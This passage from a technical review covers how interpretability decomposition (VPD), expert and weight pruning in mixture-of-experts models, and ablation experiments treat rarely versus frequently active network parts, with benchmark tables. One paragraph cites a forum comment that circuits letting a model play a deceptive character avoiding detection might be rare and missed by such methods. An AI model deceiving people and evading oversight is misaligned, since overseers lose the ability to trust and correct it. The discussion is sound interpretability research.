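where *N* is the number of tokens in a training batch and *s* is roughly the number on which subcomponent *c* is causally important. Their batches had 32,768 tokens. A subcomponent that is fully important on half of them costs about 7.0, while two that are each important on a quarter cost about 6.5 together. Splitting saves 7%. With Smith and colleagues' penalty and *p*₀ at 10%, the same split would save 42%.

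The researchers chose this form mostly by trial and error, but they also give an argument from description length. Suppose someone writes down each subcomponent's numbers with *b* bits of precision. The rounding error is then proportional to 2⁻ᵇ, and it does some damage on every token where the subcomponent matters. If the damage per token grows as the *n*th power of the error, keeping the total damage on *s* tokens below a fixed limit requires

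$$b > \frac{1}{n}\log_2 s + \text{constant}$$

With *n* = 2, accurately describing a subcomponent that matters on 100 times as many tokens takes about 3.3 more bits per number. This gives the penalty a clearer basis than the quadratic penalty has, but the argument assumes that rounding errors do equal damage in every subcomponent. The argument is also about description length, so it doesn't imply that frequent subcomponents are less real.

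Unlike a standard sparse autoencoder, VPD has a safeguard against excessive splitting, because it tests the model with supposedly unimportant subcomponents partly or fully switched on. If VPD had divided one mechanism into many narrow copies, the extra copies would add to the output and spoil it. The number of subcomponents in use stayed about the same when VPD had between half and four times the usual number available, whereas transcoders used more latents when they had larger dictionaries.

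The always-on pair also survived VPD's frequency penalty, which suggests the penalty doesn't break up every frequent mechanism. Still, Bushnaq and colleagues describe the penalty as only a proxy for simplicity and have no reason to think it is the best one.

### Rare in one dataset, common in another

Frequency also depends on the text researchers measure it on, as with the Llama 2 head that is active on code but mostly dormant on Wikipedia. A commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* suggested that some of the most important circuits to understand might be those that help a model play a deceptive character who is trying not to get caught. The commenter guessed that such circuits could be active on perhaps one token in 10,000 in the original training text, but much more often after further training if they were driving deceptive behaviour in the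 final model. A method based on the assumption that each part matters only rarely might then work poorly on them.

One of the paper's authors replied that VPD can find parts that matter on almost every token, such as the recent-token pair. Several circuits in the same layer would be hard to separate if they were all active on every token. But if they are active often but not on every token, separating them should lower the training loss, as long as they aren't always used together. The author wasn't sure how well this would work in practice.

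This reply answers the concern about frequent parts, but a circuit can also be too rare in the data used for the decomposition. If a circuit were active on one token in 10,000, a batch of 32,768 tokens would contain about three examples. If leaving it out raised the prediction error by 1 on each of those tokens, the average error would rise by only 0.0001. Keeping only the subcomponents that VPD marks as important already raises the error by 0.23, so the loss of the circuit would be too small to notice in the average.

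Smith and colleagues compared two ways of detecting harmful requests to a chat model, one using a few sparse autoencoder latents and the other using the full activations. The latents did worse, but training the autoencoders further on chat data closed about half the gap. This suggests that autoencoders trained on ordinary text had missed some information that matters in chats. They also warn that frequency-weighted interpretability scores are hard to compare across datasets, since a latent that fires more often in chats gets more weight in chat scores.

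Measuring firing frequencies again on the text of interest is a sensible check, but it works only for components that the decomposition has found. If the original data contained too few examples of a circuit, researchers may have to train a new decomposition on data where the network uses that circuit.

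## What goes wrong when activity decides which parts to prune?

Pruning means removing parts of a trained network so that it uses less memory or runs faster. To decide what to remove, engineers need a score that ranks the parts. Activity is a convenient score because they can measure it in one pass over some sample text, called calibration text, without labels, retraining, or removing each part in turn to see what breaks.

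Pruning by activity can remove a neuron that is zero on 95% of images but decisive for the other 5%. *Network Trimming* (2016), an early example of this approach, scored each neuron by its average percentage of zeros, meaning how often its output was exactly zero. In VGG-16, an image classifier, 631 neurons were zero more than 90% of the time. *Network Trimming* argued that removing such neurons should do little harm because they contribute very little to later layers. The score also leaves out how large a neuron's output is when it isn't zero.

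### How a model routes tokens to experts

The question now matters most for mixture-of-experts models, which replace the single feed-forward block in most or all layers with many smaller networks called experts. Qwen3-30B has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and uses only eight per layer for each token. This reduces computation, but the computer still has to hold every expert in memory. Loading the model takes about 57 GB, or about 30 GB with half the experts removed.

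A small component called the router gives every expert a score for each token, and the *k* experts with the highest scores process that token. A softmax over those *k* scores produces the gate weights *g*, and the layer's output for token *t* is

$$y_t = \sum_{i \in E_t} g_{i,t}\, f_{i,t}$$

where *E* is the set of chosen experts and *f* is an expert's output vector.

Removing expert *j* takes *g*·*f* out of the layer's output for every token that *j* would have processed. The router also replaces *j* with another expert and recalculates the gate weights, which changes the output further. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, checked whether this second effect changes which experts look expendable. They ranked experts by the exact change in output, and then by the length of the lost term alone, adding up each measure over about half a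 million tokens. In four models, the two rankings usually agreed on about 95% of the experts to remove, and never on less than about 85%. The lost term is therefore a good estimate of the damage from removing one expert, but when many are removed at once, the best replacement may be gone too.

### Four scores in one formula

The lost term depends on how many tokens an expert processes, how much gate weight it gets and how long its output is. Liu and colleagues showed that several popular scores combine these same quantities:

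$$S_j(b,\alpha,\beta) = \frac{1}{N_j^{\,b}} \sum_{t:\, j \in E_t} g_{j,t}^{\,\alpha}\, \|f_{j,t}\|^{\beta}$$

*N* is the number of tokens that expert *j* processes. The score is a sum over those tokens when *b* = 0 and an average when *b* = 1. Setting α or β to zero leaves out the gate weight or the output length, respectively.

Suppose expert A processes 1,000 tokens with a gate weight of 0.1 and an output of length 1, and expert B processes 50 tokens with a gate weight of 0.6 and an output of length 8.

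| Score | *b*, α, β | What it measures | A | B | Expert removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0, 0, 0 | Number of tokens | 1,000 | 50 | B |
| SEER | 0, 1, 0 | Total gate weight | 100 | 30 | B |
| EAN | 0, 0, 1 | Total output length | 1,000 | 400 | B |
| REAP | 1, 1, 1 | Average gated output length | 0.1 | 4.8 | A |

The estimated damage from removing an expert is its gate weight times the length of its output vector, summed over all tokens. This is 100 for A and 240 for B. Pruning by frequency therefore removes B, even though B contributes more in total on the same text used to count activations.

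If B had processed only ten tokens, its total would be 48, and removing A would do more damage on this text. REAP would still keep B, because its score is an average, which doesn't depend on how often an expert is used. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, designed the score this way to protect specialists that the router seldom chooses but that contribute a lot when chosen. Keeping B is sensible if the calibration text contains too few examples of what B handles, but it may waste memory if B's inputs are just as rare in actual use.

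### When counting tokens works and when it fails

Lasby and colleagues removed half the experts from Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large programming model, without retraining it. One of their tests was SWE-bench Verified, in which a model tries to fix bugs in real software projects.

| Score used for pruning | EvalPlus (coding) | SWE-bench Verified | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | 84.1% | 54.0% | 75.0% |
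| Frequency | 0.7% | 0.0% | 50.6% |
| EAN | 77.7% | 53.6% | 59.1% |
| REAP | 82.2% | 52.2% | 69.2% |

The model pruned by frequency could no longer program at all, though it still answered half the multiple-choice questions correctly. EAN also favours frequently used experts, because it sums what each expert adds across tokens, but it did far better. Counting tokens therefore seems to do the most harm when the score leaves out what the expert adds to each token.

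With lighter pruning, the choice of score can make almost no difference. Lasby and colleagues removed a quarter of the experts from Qwen3-30B, using coding text for calibration. Average coding accuracy was 55.3% with Frequency and 55.1% with REAP, compared with 55.8% for the full model.

The calibration text can matter even more than the score. Liu and colleagues also removed a quarter of the experts from a version of Qwen3-30B, first using measurements from C4, a general collection of web text. They then repeated the pruning with text that matched the test, using coding text for the coding test and mathematics text for the mathematics tests. MAN, one of their proposed scores, is the average output length without the gate weight.

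| Score and calibration text | EvalPlus (coding) | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | 87.1% | 80.2% | 92.3% |
| Frequency, general text | 0.0% | 19.6% | 90.4% |
| REAP, general text | 59.9% | 77.8% | 87.9% |
| MAN, general text | 86.8% | 79.2% | 93.7% |
| Frequency, matching text | 86.2% | 79.4% | 89.7% |

When calibrated on general text, Frequency removed experts that the model needs for programming and harder mathematics. But the model's results on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, hardly changed, and its multiple-choice average stayed within a point of the original. When the calibration text matched the task, Frequency kept nearly all of the coding ability. Frequency scores therefore depend as much on the calibration text as on the model. Liu and colleagues confirmed this by ranking experts on general, coding and mathematics text. The lists of experts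 to remove overlapped much more across the three kinds of text when the score was averaged over each expert's tokens than when it was summed.

However, averaging does not guarantee that a pruned model stays accurate. With general text, pruning by Frequency reduced coding accuracy to zero in three of the four models. In two of those models, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, none of the seven scores compared kept accuracy above 2.5%.

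How often an expert is used is a useful guide to pruning when the calibration text matches the task. With 25% of OLMoE's experts pruned, Frequency had an average rank of 3.75 among nine scores across the coding and mathematics tests, ahead of REAP at 5.62. But when Liu and colleagues removed half the experts from two models, Frequency had the worst average rank in both. It seems adequate for light pruning when engineers know what the model will be used for.

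### How much do rarely used experts contribute?

In *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could work with only its most-used experts. In DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, they kept the 48 most-used of the 64 experts in each layer and still sent each token to six experts. Average accuracy on seven mathematics tests fell from 79.7% to 69.4%. Accuracy fell from 82.6% to 49.0% on GSM8K, but only from 94.3% to 93.2% on MultiArith, a set of simpler arithmetic problems. In GPT-OSS-20B, keeping 24 of 32 experts lowered the average from 77.9% to 64.5%.

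Removing a quarter of the experts might lower accuracy whichever ones go, and this experiment didn't test removing randomly chosen experts. But He and colleagues also tried keeping every expert and letting each token use fewer of them. When GPT-OSS-20B used two experts per token instead of four, its average accuracy was 70.3%, better than after removing the least-used quarter. The same was true of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which scored 71.6% with three experts per token instead of six. Losing the rarely chosen experts seems to reduce these models' accuracy more than halving the computation on each token.

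A more careful approach uses frequency only to choose between experts that appear to do the same job. In *Is MoE Routing a Huffman Code?*, Tsao, Lin and Wang (2026) tried this on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 256 experts per layer. They described each expert by 14 numbers, which record the kinds of reasoning step it is active in and how far into a solution these steps come. They protected the most-used 10% of experts, then repeatedly found the two most similar remaining experts and removed the less-used one.

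| Experts removed | Share of all expert activations lost | GSM8K accuracy | Average length of solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 93.6% | 1,658 tokens |
| About 10% | 12.6% | 91.9% | 1,899 tokens |
| About 20% | 23.6% | 75.7% | 2,339 tokens |

The removed experts were used more often than average, even though each was the less-used member of its pair. This may be because an expert with few activations has an erratic profile that resembles few others, which would make this method less likely to remove it. The model lost little accuracy when the first tenth of its experts were removed, so a frequently used part can still be replaceable.

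Tsao and colleagues take this as evidence that the removed experts were duplicates, but the profiles show only when an expert is active. Two experts can be active at the same moments and add quite different vectors. The average similarity between profiles was at least 0.886 in every layer, so the measure hardly distinguishes most experts from one another. Removing the second tenth of the experts lowered accuracy by 16 points, which suggests that many of them weren't duplicates. The solutions also got longer at each step, which the small first drop in accuracy doesn't reflect. The accuracy tests cover only part of one benchmark, GSM8K.

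### Do rare features survive pruning better?

Engineers can also prune individual weights throughout a model instead of whole components. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) studies how this affects sparse-autoencoder latents in three small models, using two pruning methods. Magnitude pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. Wanda multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input, so it also takes activity into account.

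For each comparison, they trained one autoencoder on the original model and another on the pruned one. A latent "survived" if it and a latent in the other autoencoder were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They then sorted the original latents into fifths by firing frequency:

| Model and method | Weights removed | Rarest fifth surviving | Most frequent fifth surviving |
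|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude | 30% | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda | 30% | 85.2% | 35.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, magnitude | 30% | 26.5% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Wanda | 30% | 86.7% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda | 30% | 95.7% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda | 50% | 91.3% | 22.9% |

In 11 of 17 comparisons, the share of features that survived pruning fell with every step from the rarest fifth to the most frequent. Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning is more likely to disturb frequent features because they depend on weights that many features share. On this view, pruning destroys generic features and keeps specialised ones.

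A simpler explanation may be that the autoencoders being compared started from the same random weights. When the researchers trained two autoencoders on the same model from different starting weights, fewer than 4% of the latents matched. Yet 67% matched between the original Gemma 3 and the version left after Wanda pruned 30% of its weights. A pruned model can hardly be more similar to the original than the original is to itself, so the high figure probably comes from shared starting weights, since the researchers used a single random seed as the reference for these comparisons. A TopK autoencoder adjusts a latent mainly on the tokens where it fires, so a rare latent may stay closer to its starting direction in both runs. Repeating the comparison with different starting weights for the two autoencoders would test this.

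Even if the pattern is real, survival doesn't measure importance. A latent counts as surviving if a second autoencoder finds a similar direction, but the model could keep using the same information along a somewhat different one. Survival also doesn't track how well the pruned model works. In Gemma 3 with 30% of the weights removed, more latents survived Wanda than magnitude pruning (67% against 52%), but perplexity was worse after Wanda (822 against 333, compared with 64 for the original model).

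Borobia and colleagues tested importance by zeroing single latents and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. The 100 latents with the best matches and the 100 with the worst had almost the same effect, differing by at most 1.2%. They conclude that survival doesn't predict causal importance. However, they replaced the model's original activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and the autoencoders for the unpruned models miss 36% to 41% of the variance. This error would change the predictions whichever latent is zeroed, and it may hide real differences between latents.

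The result is consistent with the findings about experts. Weight pruning removes individual weights across the whole network and may leave a rare feature mostly intact, whereas frequency-based expert pruning removes the experts that the router seldom uses.

### Removing heads that attend to the first token

High measured activity can be a reason to remove an attention head rather than keep it. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* ranks heads by the average attention they give to the first token and permanently removes those that rank highest, unlike the experiments that zeroed idle heads separately for each input.

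The researchers first removed heads one at a time and tested the models on MMLU. Removing a head with a high sink score barely changed accuracy, while removing one with a low score had more variable effects and sometimes caused a clear drop. They then removed many heads together by zeroing each head's part of the attention block's output matrix. For comparison, they used Wanda-SP, a version of Wanda that removes whole components. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, the results were:

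| Model | Multiple choice, full model | Sink heads removed | GSM8K, full model | Sink heads removed | Wanda-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 64.8% | 64.1% | 39.2% | 26.3% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 66.9% | 49.1% | 44.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 64.9% | 64.3% | 86.1% | 31.7% | 18.8% |

Removing the sink heads barely affected accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but Qwen3 4B lost nearly two-thirds of its accuracy on GSM8K, where it has to write out a solution. Pruning by sink score still preserved more accuracy on GSM8K than Wanda-SP did in every model.

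The researchers measured the sink scores on MMLU questions, just as the model was about to answer. A head that is idle at that point may be active halfway through a calculation, just as the Llama 2 head is mostly dormant on Wikipedia but needed for code. Small errors can also accumulate as the model writes. Either effect could explain the drop on GSM8K, and measuring sink scores on worked solutions would help separate the two.

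The ranking of pruning methods also depends on the metric. At a 25% pruning ratio, removing sink heads from Llama 3.1 8B raised perplexity from 7.71 to 20.55, while Wanda-SP raised it to 10.75. But the model without its sink heads scored higher on multiple choice, with 63.1% against 57.2% for Wanda-SP.

Such heads can still add small, nearly constant vectors to the residual stream. The researchers removed these vectors without replacing them, which may have caused some of this damage.

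### Putting the constant back

Removing a nearly constant neuron outright is like zeroing a massive activation, because both remove a constant that later layers may depend on. Adding the neuron's average contribution to the next layer's bias solves this problem.

Suppose the next layer computes *Wh* + *b*, where *h* lists the neurons' outputs, each of which is a mean μ plus a deviation. If *P* is the set of neurons to remove and *w* with subscript *j* is the column of *W* that multiplies neuron *j*, the new bias is

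$$b' = b + \sum_{j \in P} w_j\,\mu_j$$

Only the deviations are then lost. For a single neuron with variance σ², the average squared error in the layer's output falls from

$$\|w_j\|^2(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2) \quad\text{to}\quad \|w_j\|^2\sigma_j^2$$

If a neuron's output averages 10 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and its column of outgoing weights has length 1, removing it outright gives a mean squared error of 100.01. Adding its mean contribution to the next layer's bias reduces the error to 0.01. Even if the network depended on the neuron's output, the neuron can then be removed, because the bias supplies the constant.

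*Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2023) applies this idea to language models. Its score combines how much a channel varies with the size of the weights that read it, and each removed channel leaves its average behind as a bias. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) likewise removes the neurons that vary least, and *Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration* (2026) still uses the same kind of score and correction, but with calibration text from several domains. *MoNE* (2025) extends the method to whole experts. It replaces those whose output varies least with a "novice", a constant vector equal to the expert's average output. (Liu and colleagues included MoNE's score in their comparison, but they removed the low-scoring experts entirely, so their results don't test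 the replacement.)

Variance is a better guide than activity for parts that are always on, but it can still undervalue rare ones. A neuron that equals *a* on a share *p* of tokens and zero on the rest has variance

$$\sigma^2 = p(1-p)\,a^2$$

which is equally small whether *p* is 0.1% or 99.9%. With *a* = 10, the variance is about 0.1 in both cases. A neuron that merely wobbles around its average with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a variance of 0.25, so if their outgoing weights are equal, the score removes the rare neuron first. The new bias then supplies 0.01 on every token, including the one in a thousand where the neuron would have supplied 10.

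This correction also can't replace massive activations, because they occur on only a few tokens of a text. A value of 2,557 on one token in 4,096 averages about 0.6 per token, and adding 0.6 to every token would not recreate it. A replacement has to supply the original constant value on the right token.

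## Which experiments separate bookkeeping from parts that shape behaviour?

To find out what a part of a network does, researchers have to change it and see what happens to the output. One test is rarely enough, because a constant that later layers rely on and a signal that carries the answer can both seem essential when removed. Researchers can usually tell them apart with a sequence of tests, as long as they know how each test can fail.

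### Removing, averaging and swapping

An example with two imaginary parts, A and B, shows what the usual interventions measure. The output is the sum of their values, so each has a readout weight of 1, and an intervention's effect is the squared change in the output. Part A is always active, with an average value of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. Part B is active on 0.1% of tokens, independently of A, and its value is 10 whenever it is active.

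Researchers usually start with zero ablation and then try mean ablation. A further option is to swap in the part's value from another input, which Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call resample ablation. As with a pruned neuron, zero ablation of a part with mean μ and variance σ² has an average effect of μ² + σ², and mean ablation has an effect of σ². A swap with a random input has an effect of 2σ², because the old value and the new one both vary. For A and B this gives:

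| Intervention | A, all tokens | B, all tokens | A, where B fires | B, where B fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 101 | 0.1 | 101 | 100 |
| Mean ablation | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 99.8 |
| Swap with a random input | 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 99.9 |

A looks about 1,000 times as important as B under zero ablation over all tokens. That comparison suits an engineer who plans to delete one of them without replacing it. But A's constant value, which a bias could supply, accounts for 100 of its score of 101. Mean ablation reduces A's lead to a factor of ten. An engineer who can replace the deleted part with its average should use this figure, because it measures how much each part's variation matters over ordinary text.

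On the tokens where B fires, mean ablation reverses the order, and B has about 100 times the effect of A. Explaining the output on those tokens requires this comparison, because averaging over all tokens hides B's effect among the 999 in every 1,000 where B does nothing.

If zeroing a part does great damage but replacing its activation with the average (mean ablation) does almost none, the part supplies a constant, as the massive activations in Llama 2 do. If mean ablation also does damage, the part's variation matters. But a part can have a describable job even if mean ablation is harmless. For example, VPD's always-on pair would still make heads attend to recent tokens if its activation were constant, so mean ablation wouldn't reveal that job.

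A swap is more informative when researchers choose the other input deliberately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents" and "The parent", which call for "are" and "is". If replacing a part's value in the first opening with its value from the second shifts the model's preference towards "is", the part carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural. A constant part has the same value in both openings, so swapping it has no effect.

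In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) swapped neuron values between true and false versions of the same factual statement, which the model had to label "True" or "False". In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, swapping the values of just one or two neurons removed between 53% and 57% of the margin between the scores of the right and wrong labels. These neurons carry information about the verdict, which comparing their average activity with that of other neurons wouldn't show.

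### Freezing normalisation

Any intervention that changes the length of the residual stream also changes the divisor in the next normalisation step, which rescales everything else. Rushing and Nanda worked out the consequence for a head in the last layer, where only the final normalisation can respond. If *S* is the divisor before the ablation and *S*′ the divisor after it, the score of the correct next token changes by

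$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, meaning what its output itself adds to the score. Suppose the score is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. Removing the head lowers the score by only 0.21, because the smaller divisor enlarges everything that remains.

The choice of ablation affects how often the divisor shrinks. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens on which the head helped most. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens with a swap, 99% with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. Zeroing another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's score, even though the head had been supporting that token.

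Researchers separate the two effects by repeating the ablation with the divisor held at its original value. If the effect remains, the part acts through what it writes into the residual stream. If most of the effect disappears, the part acts by setting the scale, as the entropy latents in Gemma 2 2B do. The network would never combine the ablated vector with the original divisor on its own, so this test is best used to estimate how much of an effect comes through each route.

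### Changing the text and naming the behaviour

A part that does nothing on one kind of text may be essential on another, like the Llama 2 head that works on code and is mostly idle on Wikipedia. Comparing two similar prompts can also separate general machinery from parts that serve one answer. Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to find the subcomponents behind "her" in "The princess lost her crown" and "his" in "The prince lost his crown". They found 150 for the first sentence and 160 for the second, and 95 were the same subcomponents at the same positions. The shared ones include those that respond to "lost" by predicting a pronoun, while those that carry the information that the princess is female appear only in the first set.

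Researchers also have to decide what to measure. Instead of average prediction error, which can hide the loss of a rare behaviour, they can use the margin for one named behaviour, such as the score of "are" minus the score of "is". Arora and colleagues use this margin to test a whole set of neurons. They first apply mean ablation to everything outside the set and calculate

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{set})-m(\text{none})}{m(\text{full model})-m(\text{none})}$$

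where *m* is the margin with only the named parts left intact. If the full model's margin is 4, the margin with nothing intact is 0, and the set alone gives 3.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. They then ablate the set itself and put the margin that remains into the same formula, which should give a result near zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons came close to passing both tests for agreement between subject and verb. This is good evidence that the neurons shape the behaviour, since the set is both nearly sufficient and hard to do without.

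Measuring an unrelated behaviour as well helps rule out a change of scale. If a part sets the scale of the final vector, removing it changes all margins by roughly the same factor, whereas removing a part with a more specific role should change one margin much more than the others. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed two subcomponents that help their model close an angle bracket, much of the lost probability went to other delimiters. The model seemed to retain the information that something needed closing, but not which symbol to use.

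### Which token, and how large a change?

A latent may fire on hundreds of tokens, but researchers who ablate it usually measure the effect on the token where it fires most strongly. That token depends on the autoencoder's own activations, so the same latent in another autoencoder may be tested on a different token. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) tested how much this matters. For each of two Gemma models, Noël trained six autoencoders with different settings, such as the learning rate. All six started from the same weights, so Noël could follow the same latent through all of them.

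Any two of these autoencoders picked the same token for only 13.9% of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 11.3% in Gemma 3 1B. In Gemma 2 2B, choosing at random among the tokens where each latent fires would give 3.5% agreement. Agreement fell with more test text because there were more tokens to choose from. Google's released autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B agreed more often, but still on only 30% to 48% of the latents that matched across a pair.

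Testing every autoencoder's version of a latent at the same token reduces the apparent differences between versions. When each version was tested at its own preferred tokens, these differences seemed to account for 7.6% of the variance in measured effects in Gemma 2 2B. At shared tokens, this share was indistinguishable from zero. In Gemma 3 1B, it fell from 11.9% to 2.4%, or to 6.3% with a different rule for choosing the shared tokens.

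Comparing latents on a shared token is fair, but one token may not be representative. In one of Noël's analyses, differences between tokens for the same latent accounted for 67.4% of the variance, and position in the text and strength of activation explained almost none of this. A single number for a latent's causal effect can therefore mislead, so researchers should report how much the effect varies over several tokens.

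Frequent latents could also seem more important simply because removing them changes the residual stream more. Removing a latent subtracts its activation times its direction from the stream, so latents with larger activations cause larger changes. The median change had a length of 3.60 for the rarest tenth of latents and 14.76 for the most frequent tenth.

Noël compared the rarest tenth of latents in a trained autoencoder with latents of matching frequency in an untrained, random one. The comparison used the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones. The trained latents had only 0.68 times the effect of the random ones by raw divergence, but 1.69 times the effect when the divergence was divided by the length of the change. Both differences were statistically significant, though the groups contained only 40 and 35 latents. After the correction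 for length, firing frequency didn't predict causal effect in either autoencoder.

The raw effect measures what the model loses when the latent is removed at its usual strength, while the corrected effect is closer to a measure of how sensitive the model is to the latent's direction. The correction may also be incomplete, because for small changes, KL divergence grows with roughly the square of the change's length. A change four times as long would have about 16 times the effect, and still about four times the effect per unit of length.

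The first token can also distort such results, because its vector is very long and autoencoders reconstruct it badly. Explained variance measures how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than using the average. Including the first position lowered this score from 0.863 to −3.5 for one released autoencoder. A score averaged over all positions can therefore mostly reflect the error on a single bookkeeping token.

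Causal tests need a random control too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained autoencoders whose encoder or decoder stayed at or near its random starting values. These scored 0.73 on a test of whether editing latents can make precise changes to a model's output, while fully trained autoencoders scored 0.72. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the autoencoder's training found a unit the model itself uses.

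Ablation also cannot test a signal that the autoencoder never learned. Korznikov and colleagues tried four autoencoder designs on artificial data with 3,200 known features of widely varying frequency. Three of the designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all among the most frequent. Causal tests on the latents of such an autoencoder would therefore miss nearly all the rare features.

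### Values the network never produces

Part A stays near 10, so zero is far outside its usual range, although it is a normal value for part B. Suppose a later neuron outputs max(0, 5 − *a*), where *a* is A's value. The neuron normally outputs 0, but zeroing A makes it output 5. Any damage this causes will count towards A's measured importance, even though the neuron normally contributes nothing.

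*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate hidden pathways. In constructed examples, such a pathway produced exactly the result a researcher's wrong hypothesis predicted, so the hypothesis seemed to pass its test. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that these false confirmations are hard to detect in a real network, because nobody knows beforehand which interventions succeed for the right reason.

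Mean ablation reduces the problem for part A but doesn't always avoid it. For example, a part that is 0 on half of all tokens and 10 on the other half never takes its average value of 5. Values swapped in from another input do occur naturally, though perhaps never alongside the new input's other activations.

Ahmad and colleagues put all these interventions on one scale. Take a pair of prompts that call for opposite answers, and let *m* be the midpoint of a part's two values and Δ its value on the other prompt minus its value on this one. Setting the part to *v* then gives a "dose" of

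$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

At λ = 1 the part keeps its own value, at λ = 0 it takes the midpoint of the two values and no longer distinguishes the prompts, and at λ = −1 it takes the other prompt's value. Suppose part A is 11 on a true statement and 9 on its false partner. Zero ablation on the true statement gives λ = −10, which is ten times as far from the midpoint as the partner's value. When a part has a large constant and a small signal, zero ablation therefore adds far too much of the opposite signal. Moving the part in steps from λ = 1 to λ = −1 tests the signal's effect more gently, because the part stays between two values that occur naturally.

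### When other parts make up for the loss

An ablation can also understate a part's importance, because later parts may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a model with 7 billion parameters and compared each attention layer's direct effect on the score of the most likely token with its total effect. The total effect is how much that score changes when researchers ablate the layer and the rest of the network responds.

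On 1,209 factual prompts, the total effect of an ablation was usually smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation can also disrupt later layers. For ablations in the middle layers, later layers restored about 70% of the loss. In some cases another attention layer contributed more after the ablation. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the most likely token's score, also lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn against taking a weak ablation effect as proof that a part is unimportant.

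Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair when they removed single heads on ordinary text. They define it as the change in the score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so researchers can't correct every ablation result by multiplying it by the same factor. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to normalisation.

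When GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help copy "Mary" to the output. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the margin between the right and wrong names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads had roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

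If a backup is completely dormant, ablating it in the intact model looks exactly like ablating an irrelevant part. Gong and colleagues therefore ablate each candidate *u* twice, once with the main set *S* in place and once without it:

$$\text{score}(u) = E(u\mid S\text{ removed})-E(u\mid S\text{ present})$$

*E* is the size of the change in the model's predictions when *u* is ablated. A part whose effect stays the same scores zero, however important it is, while a backup scores high. The score ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Holding normalisation fixed raised the 94% to 98%, so a change of scale doesn't explain the result. Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage but lowered the figure to about 40%, which suggests that these heads back up a particular job and don't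 just respond to any disturbance.

Ahmad and colleagues doubt that compensation is a reaction to damage. Suppose one part adds 4 to a score and a later part always subtracts a quarter of whatever was added, leaving 3. Removing the first part lowers the score by only 3, because the later part then has nothing to subtract. In their true-or-false task, 68 of 81 later directions changed nearly in proportion to the size of the intervention, and 52 of those, which they call "counterweights", opposed it in this way. Seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's name task also follow this rule, including heads that earlier work had described as backups.

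Their evidence comes mainly from one task and one answer position, so it doesn't show that all self-repair works this way. In their tests, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate. Much of the difference may come from the interventions used, since replacing a value with its opposite doesn't necessarily reduce the residual stream's norm as removing a head does.

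*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that compensation also occurs when heads stay active but researchers store their weights in only four bits. Before calling a part idle, researchers should test it again with its likely partners removed. A sink head that does nothing in the intact model might be a backup for another part, and a frequently active part might seem dispensable because it has a backup.

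### Parts that matter only together

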